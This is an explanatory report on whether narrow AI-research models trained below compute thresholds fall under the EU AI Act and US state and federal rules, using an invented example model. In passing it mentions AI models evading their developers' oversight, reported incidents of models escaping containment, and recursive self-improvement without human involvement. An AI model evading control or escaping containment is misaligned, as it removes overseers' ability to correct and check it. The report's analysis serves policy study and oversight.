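# Narrow AI Research Models and Training-Compute Thresholds

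## Training compute and narrow research models

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Several laws use it to decide which models are subject to safety requirements, with thresholds of 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States. The rationale is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Most of the evidence for this comes from general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and specialized models may differ. A model that is good at AI research might speed up AI development even if its training compute is below the legal thresholds.

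If small, narrow models can speed up AI research, a company could use one that carries few legal duties to develop more heavily regulated models sooner, and regulators might learn of it late. If they can't, leaving them lightly regulated does little harm.

### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, the developer feeds in text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to slightly improve the model's predictions.

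The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns a broad base of patterns from billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. The developer may fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples, or apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. Reinforcement learning works especially well where software can check the answer. It therefore suits a research model, whose work can be tested by whether a program runs or whether a change to a training recipe lowers the error.

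Computation used for inference, which is running a model after training, does not count as training compute. Many recent models need more computation for inference than older ones did because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, which chip makers use for the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations performed during training, regardless of speed. It gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

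Nobody has to count the operations one at a time. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, in which the algorithm works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token, as Erben, Negele and colleagues explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre:

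training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula, with worked examples, in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while training one with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with fewer parameters takes more compute, so for the purpose of these laws, a "small" model is one trained with little compute.

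The formula leaves out some operations, mainly in the parts of the network that need more computation as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two. A difference that large could matter a good deal to a developer just under a threshold, but hardly at all to one far below it.

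Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small learned router picks a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, to process each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a layer with 128 experts, of which the router picks four per token. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, those used to process a given token, and their number can be far below the total.

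Published compute figures are not always comparable. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) compares small models by this formula, using active parameters, but the figure for its own model excludes reinforcement learning, and the figures for the other models vary in which stages of training they include.

### The example model

Take an invented case, the example model. An AI company trains it for its own machine-learning researchers and for nobody else. It has 30 billion parameters, all of them active, and the company pre-trains it on 10 trillion tokens of code, scientific papers and logs of past experiments:

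6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Reinforcement learning on research tasks adds 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of about 2 × 10^24. That is a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the American one. A mixture-of-experts model with 300 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, would use the same total compute if trained on the same data.

Ten trillion tokens is a great deal of specialised text. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that all the high-quality text on the public internet comes to about that amount, so the company would have to rely heavily on its own logs and on text generated by other models. The share for reinforcement learning, a tenth of the total, looks moderate. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, but Erben and colleagues use an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek then spent about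 20% of the compute budget for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. For a model built only for work that software can partly score, a tenth may even be low.

A mid-sized company could easily obtain the hardware to train the example model. An Nvidia H100, a newer chip than the A100, peaks near 10^15 operations a second, and developers usually get between 20% and 60% of the peak. At 40%, a thousand H100s would finish the training in about 58 days. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B.

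Running the model takes little compute by comparison. Inference needs only the forward pass, two operations per parameter, so each token takes about 6 × 10^10 FLOP. The company's copies would have to process about 33 trillion tokens to use as much compute as training did. They might well do that over a year of heavy research, but the training compute would still be 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

This scenario assumes that the company uses its model for its own research and never releases it. Such internal use would not be unusual. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI* that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them to the public. Their report covers a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from leading AI companies and others.

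### Specialists, scaffolds and search systems

People use "narrow research AI" for at least three different things, and a training threshold can apply to only some of them.

The example model is specialised, and its skill lies in its own parameters. Its developer produced that skill through a training run whose compute can be totalled in FLOP. Lawmakers could therefore cover the model by setting the training-compute threshold low enough, provided that the law also applied to specialised models.

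A scaffold is ordinary software around a model that lets it run code, search and try again after a failure. For example, The AI Scientist-v2, which Bengio and colleagues list among AI agents, uses existing language models to work on machine-learning papers. Such a system may look narrow because it does nothing except research, but the model inside it is general. Writing the scaffold takes no training operations, so it can't lift a model over a compute threshold, however much better the combination is at research, and a model already above the threshold is covered by the law anyway. The definition that Erben and colleagues propose for European regulators has the same consequence, because it counts only computation that contributes directly to changes in the model's parameters.

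Search systems look for a better version of one kind of object, such as a chip layout or a method of multiplying matrices in fewer steps. They propose candidates, score them, keep the best and repeat. A search system with no trained network has no training compute to measure, but some contain a neural network that trains on the results of the search, so they do have training compute. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero shows how this compute would be counted, although it searched for moves in a board game, Go. It learned entirely from games against itself. Erben and colleagues put the search behind each move at about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move at 10^11. They would count both, because the search produced training data specific to that network at that point in its training. They also do not class AlphaGo Zero as "general-purpose", so a threshold that applied only to general-purpose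 models would not cover it, however much compute it used.

Some real systems are hard to classify. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves algorithms. These include algorithms for training the models it runs on, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. AlphaEvolve runs a search, but general language models write the candidates, so for a training threshold it counts as a scaffold.

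### The stages of AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems better. For present purposes it has five stages: ideas, code, running experiments, low-level chip code, and reading results. Suppose a team suspects, perhaps from another group's paper, that a model learns faster if it is trained on short documents first. Someone must design a fair comparison to test this. Engineers then write the code, start the training runs and watch for crashes. If the runs are slow, a specialist may rewrite the kernels, the low-level programs that tell a chip how to carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. A faster kernel also reduces the chip time needed for every later experiment. Finally, the team has to decide whether the gain is real or due to chance, and what to try next.

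Toner and colleagues draw their main distinction between the tasks of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and choosing among them, and those of research engineers, such as writing code and finding bugs. AI took on engineering tasks first. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, identified coding and debugging as the most likely places for a speed-up. By the end of November 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* described AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, the agents also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) reports a similar account from an OpenAI employee, who said the company has largely automated the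 training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that humans direct.

Governments care about this partly because of oversight. Toner and colleagues argue that as AI systems do more of the research, people will understand and check less of it. Governments also worry about speed, because faster research would give officials and companies less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond to it. The AI Security Institute says tools for cyberattacks and biological misuse are among the abilities that could arrive sooner. The institute and the US standards agency NIST both evaluate models for skills related to autonomous AI research, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025).

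The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Definitions differ on how much humans are involved. The AI Security Institute notes that the term often means full automation, without human intervention. In *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, requires only that a system improve its own design, training or code and then use the improved version to improve further. Under this looser definition, a company whose staff still direct the process might already qualify, and the think tank describes the property as emerging inside leading AI companies. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had the stricter sense in mind when he warned that the process could remove humans from the loop and called for urgent international agreement, as Woollacott reports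 in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026). Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed widely about how likely such a runaway process is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and worth preparing for.

On its own, the example model meets neither definition, because it does not retrain itself and the company's staff choose what it works on. It is AI R&D automation, Toner and colleagues' broader term for any use of AI that accelerates AI research. How much it matters depends on how much sooner it would help the company reach larger models, including models that could do the research without the staff.

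## What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models sets two levels of duties. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Only these additional duties are very relevant to the dangers of faster AI research.

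The example model would fall under them only if it were general-purpose, were on the EU market and carried systemic risk. The European Commission, which enforces the chapter through its AI Office, issued guidelines on all three conditions in July 2025. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

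### Is the example model general-purpose?

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Because this definition contains no number, the European Commission added an indicative one. It expects a model to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including code) or produce images or video from text. Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. An earlier working paper had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission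 raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models in its sample, trained by academic groups and research non-profits, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

At 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the example model is at twenty times this figure, and it writes both code and text. But the criterion is only a starting point. The Commission lists models trained with 10^24 FLOP that are still too narrow if they can do only the job they were built for:

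- transcribing speech, or generating speech from text
- sharpening images or filling in their missing parts
- playing chess or video games
- modelling weather or physical systems
- generating music or sound effects

The example model does a wider range of work than any of these. It proposes ideas, writes programs, runs experiments and interprets the results, so it could probably write most other kinds of software too. Its training data is specialised, though, whereas the Commission's example of a model that does count, also at 10^24 FLOP, was trained on a broad range of natural language. The Commission expects exceptions to its criterion to be rare, so the example model is probably general-purpose. A model that could only rewrite kernels would be much easier to classify as too narrow, even with the same training compute.

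### Is it on the market?

The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". Most of the Commission's examples involve giving outsiders access, such as through a download, a cloud service or a chatbot. The exception is a model that a company uses internally for work that is essential to what it supplies to others or that affects people's rights in the EU.

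This exception comes from recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law. The recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so an internal model is more likely to be exempt if it is also below the systemic-risk threshold.

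Whether the example model is "essential" to a product is debatable. Suppose its developer sells a chatbot and uses the model to work out how to train the next version. If the model were switched off, the current chatbot would still work and staff could continue the research more slowly, which suggests the model is not essential. The answer might change if the company could no longer produce new versions without the model. The Commission's guidelines contain no example close to this case.

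Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use and sets out several arguments that it does. One is that "placing on the market" can include a company's own business use, though Pistillo thinks this may stretch the ordinary meaning too far. Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive, which is that the Act also covers AI systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU. Once the company connects the example model to a scaffold, the combination is arguably such a system. Under recital 97, a model that a company builds into its own system counts as placed on the market when the company puts that system into service.

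However, the exemption for purely internal processes comes straight after that passage in the recital and applies "in any case". The natural reading is that the exemption takes priority, even for a model inside a system.

The Act can apply to a company in California whose staff and computers are all outside the EU, because it covers AI systems abroad if their output is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff. Even if the Act covers the system, its duties for models would not automatically apply, because the Act states the scope for models separately.

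Three provisions on research could exclude the example model even if these arguments succeed.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The example model was built only for machine-learning research, so it is exempt if research aimed at a commercial product counts as "scientific", which is uncertain. Pistillo generally favours reading the Act to cover internal use, but still excludes models built and used solely for scientific research. Specialisation makes this exemption easier to claim, because a general chatbot that staff also use for legal work or recruitment would not qualify.

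Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, takes this to mean the period before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the company could train and test the example model freely, but the exemption would end once its researchers began using it in their work. The company might reply that all this work is development of its next model, which is not yet on the market either. That argument would extend the exemption to the tools used to develop a model.

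The third provision is the exclusion in Article 3(63). Read literally, it could cover the example model permanently, since the company uses the model for research and never markets it. The wording also allows a narrower reading, in which the exclusion covers only prototypes on their way to release.

The example model is probably not on the market under the Act, but it would be if its developer sold access to it in the EU.

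### Does it carry systemic risk?

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The example model used a fifth of that amount, so it does not trigger the presumption.

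A provider whose model will cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this. Companies plan large training runs, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins, and notification may be due before the model exists. The provider can argue that its model is an exception because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards that reduce the risk are not grounds for an exception.

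The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the list of factors in Annex XIII, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. It also includes the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its reach among business users.

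The example model would score low on reach because it has no outside users, but it might score high on autonomy and tools. The Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models but does not specify whether it must match them in every area. It is therefore less clear how to treat a model that matches the best at running machine-learning experiments but is far behind them at everything else.

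The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. As Pistillo notes, it lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk. Recital 110 of the Act also mentions the risk of models training other models. Neither automatically makes a research model a systemic-risk model, but both would help the Commission justify designating one based on its research ability.

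The Commission would first have to know that the model exists, and the company has no duty to notify it of a model below the threshold. The Commission might learn of the example model if the company also sells a larger, systemic-risk model and has signed the Code. Signatories must give a high-level description of how they plan to develop such a model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. The company could mention the example model in that description, but the report would still be about the larger model and would not require the company to evaluate the example model.

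The Commission cannot designate the example model under this chapter if Article 2(6) exempts it or if it is too narrow to be general-purpose.

### How the EU counts training compute

For the 10^23 criterion, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, which can be much more.

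| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded data | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs are used for distillation | No |
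| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Exploratory experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

Synthetic data could make a large difference for the example model. Its total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP covers the training itself. Now suppose that half of its 10 trillion training tokens came from another model, with 100 billion active parameters, and that the company kept the data private. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating 5 trillion tokens would add:

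2 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 10^24 FLOP

The total would rise to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. But if the company generated ten tokens for every one it kept, the discarded text would also count, and generating the data would add 10^25 FLOP. The example model would then reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the threshold, although its training run had not changed. This is a wasteful way to make a dataset, but it shows that a developer can't work out its position under the Act from parameters and training tokens alone.

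Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The developer must count the computation used to generate those outputs if they are private, but not the computation used to train the larger model. The smaller model could therefore gain some of the ability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, while the developer counts only a small part of the total computation involved.

Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%, and every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

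### Starting from an existing model

The company could also save money by adapting an existing model for research. Its duties would then depend on whose model it was.

If the company fine-tuned its own flagship model, the Commission would normally treat the result as the same model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include any later development by the same provider. A research version of a systemic-risk model would therefore also be classed as a systemic-risk model, however little compute the fine-tuning used.

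Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company modifying it would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become the provider. If the company used all of the example model's compute, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, on research training, it would use only about 5% of the original compute. It would then have a specialised version of a model well above the systemic-risk threshold without taking on a provider's duties.

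If modifying a systemic-risk model takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, the modified version is also presumed to carry systemic risk. If the original's compute is unknown and can't be estimated, the cut-off is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the cut-off and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

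So a company that has its own large model has a reason to train a separate small specialist model, while a company that doesn't has a reason to adapt someone else's large model. In either case, if the company used the resulting model only internally, there would be the same doubts about whether the Act applies at all.

### The rules in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes, withdraw a model from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

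The AI Office has begun enforcement and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could be one of the few ways for it to learn about an unreleased research model. Its resources are limited, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

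Visible enforcement has so far concerned large developers. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. The panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026, contributed questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office included automated AI research in a review of technical developments for the Act's advisory forum in November. The newsletter also describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare, including their compute use. The most demanding duties currently depend largely on those declarations.

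The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which is based on the law as of 27 July 2026 and includes the Digital Omnibus amendments to the Act. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the Act. Under Article 51, it must do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

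Most of the pressure to use this power has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that as of April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although dozens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. Raising the threshold would leave the example model even further below it.

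It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below 10^25 FLOP. Its November account of the scientific panel's work mentions neither a designation nor an alert that could lead to one.

### Which gap matters most

For the example model, internal use is the most important gap. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, the model would be above it, and recital 97 would favour applying the rules even to internal use. But the company could rely on the research exemptions in Articles 2 and 3, which carry more legal weight than a recital. It could also argue that its specialist model is not among the most advanced models.

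If the Act clearly covered internal research models but kept the current threshold, the example model would probably face the basic duties on documentation and copyright, which do little about the speed of AI research. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model. Full coverage would therefore require both a clear rule on internal use and either a lower threshold or a designation.

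The generality test matters less, because a model that can do most of a machine-learning researcher's job is unlikely to be too narrow to meet it. The test would matter more for a tool that did only one part of that job.

Without amending the Act, the Commission could lower the threshold and clarify in its guidelines when an internal model is "essential" to a product. Removing the research exemptions would require an amendment. If the company began selling access to the example model in the EU, the internal-use problem would largely disappear, and the threshold would become the main gap.

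## What US federal and state rules cover

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of the most powerful models, and several bills are pending in Congress. The usual threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the EU's and fifty times the example model's training compute. Most of these laws and bills also apply only to models built for general use, so they may not cover a narrow research model, whatever its training compute.

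### Executive Order 14110 and its biological threshold

The 10^26 figure entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department on how they trained, tested and secured "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models powerful enough to threaten national security. It defined the term in two complementary ways, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains. The first described models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, many possible uses, and high performance at dangerous tasks. The second was a technical test that was to apply until the department wrote its own. It required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological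 sequences.

Biological sequences are strings of letters representing DNA, RNA and proteins. A model trained on them might help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin even if it can't answer a question in English, and developers can train a useful one with far less compute than a leading chatbot needs. So the order set a threshold for these models a thousand times lower than its general one. This is the clearest US precedent for regulating a narrow model at a level of compute that would be harmless in a general model. If a similar threshold applied to models trained mainly on machine-learning research, the example model, at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, would be at twenty times the threshold.

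That threshold would be harder to write. Biological sequences are easy to recognise, and few general models train mostly on them. But the example model learned from code, scientific papers and experiment logs, and ordinary coding assistants also train on large amounts of code. A rule for models trained primarily on code would cover many models that have nothing to do with AI research. A rule that counted only experiment logs would miss the example model unless logs made up most of its data.

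The company could also add slightly more than 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so that specialised text no longer made up most of the data. This would raise pre-training compute from 1.8 × 10^24 to about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and add roughly 52 days on the same thousand chips. The total would still be under a twentieth of the general threshold.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and neither threshold has applied since. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had published the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls on advanced chips. The framework also restricted the export of model weights, which are a trained model's parameters, if the developer kept them private and had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework, the Trump administration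 announced that it would rescind it. Because the framework dealt with sending weights abroad, it would have had little effect on a company using its own model in an American laboratory, however much compute the company had used to train it.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

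The law regulates developers of "frontier models". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. To be a foundation model, an AI model must meet three conditions:

- its developer trained it on a broad data set
- its developer designed it for generality of output
- it is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also notes. The statute does not mention synthetic data, which greatly affects the EU's count. The omission makes no difference to the example model, because even the EU's highest count for it, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is about an eighth of the Californian threshold.

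SB 53 has no separate rule for distilled models. A distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually, report their assessments of those risks to the state, and protect whistleblowers, according to ZwillGen (2025), a law firm. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human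 oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 is much clearer than the EU's AI Act about internal use. A model can be a frontier model before anyone outside the company has access to it. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using such models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Internal use was the biggest obstacle to covering the example model in Europe, but in California the obstacles are the definition of a foundation model and the compute threshold.

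California's legislature found that foundation models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). This finding covers smaller general models, but it does not cover a specialised model that matches the frontier in one respect and is behind it in most others.

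The Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Which companies the law should cover is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Ziosi, 2026), lists this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Ziosi also expects the state to need a response to recursive self-improvement.

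### New York, Illinois and distilled models

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow California's general approach. All three laws deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

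The New York bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It did not require the model to be general. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if training the smaller model cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

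The distillation clause came closest of any provision in these state texts to covering small but capable models, and the example model shows how hard such a clause is to draft. Suppose the company trained it on the outputs of a frontier model. Running a thousand H100s for 58 days takes about 1.4 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that costs $4.2 million, so the model would fall just short of the $5 million minimum, but at $3.60 it would exceed it.

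Another difficulty was that the bill defined distillation as training a smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. The example model might match its teacher at running experiments but be far worse at law, medicine or conversation, so the company could reasonably argue that the two models' capabilities were not equivalent.

### The bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has no generality test. It would cover any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to give the government code, training data and model weights on request. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The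 example model would fall outside this bill only because its training compute is below the threshold.

The main series of House proposals began in June 2026 with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It defines "foundation model" and "frontier model", but the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office gives no compute figure. Like SB 53, the draft set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million and required their safety frameworks to cover both internal and external deployment. Large developers would also have to hire government-licensed independent verification organisations to check whether they complied and whether their frameworks were adequate.

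The draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later, the two sponsors turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes that speed as surprising.

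That bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same three-part definition of a foundation model as SB 53, the same threshold of 10^26 operations and almost the same rule for what counts towards it. It also has no separate clause for distilled models. The main change is in how it sorts developers, which depends on their spending as well as their revenue:

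| Tier | Test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model or started to (at any time) | Publish a report when deploying a new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for an annual audit; report on risks from internal use every three months |
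| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed independent verifier continuing access to assess its safety practices, including for internal use |

Spending on the example model would count towards these totals, because the bill includes all spending on AI development, training and evaluation. But the higher tiers apply only to companies that are already frontier developers. A company with $20 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill.

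A new official in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to consider better algorithms, among other things. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold meant to keep covering that capability. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

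The July bill would also limit what states could do about this. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says that states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, independent audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the laws this clause targets. If Congress passed the bill in that form, states would face a serious legal obstacle to extending such duties to smaller research models, and federal officials could not lower the threshold themselves.

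Trahan has since changed her position on the states. On 19 November 2026, she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that the revision would set a federal minimum and add recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. The July version covered AI research only if it led to one of the listed harms, such as a model evading control. Under the new category, companies would have to assess the risks of the research process itself. The effect on the example model depends on whether the revision keeps the July requirement that a catastrophic risk arise from a frontier model. If it does, a company would have to assess a large model that helps to build its successor, but a smaller specialist model doing the same work could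 be exempt.

By early December, there were two more proposals besides Trahan's revision. The SAFE AI Act is a House discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act is from Senator Adam Schiff. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that none of the three would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require a licence before release, so it would not cover a model that its developer never releases. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal deployment as well as before release, and would allow limits on automated AI research. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, since Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision.

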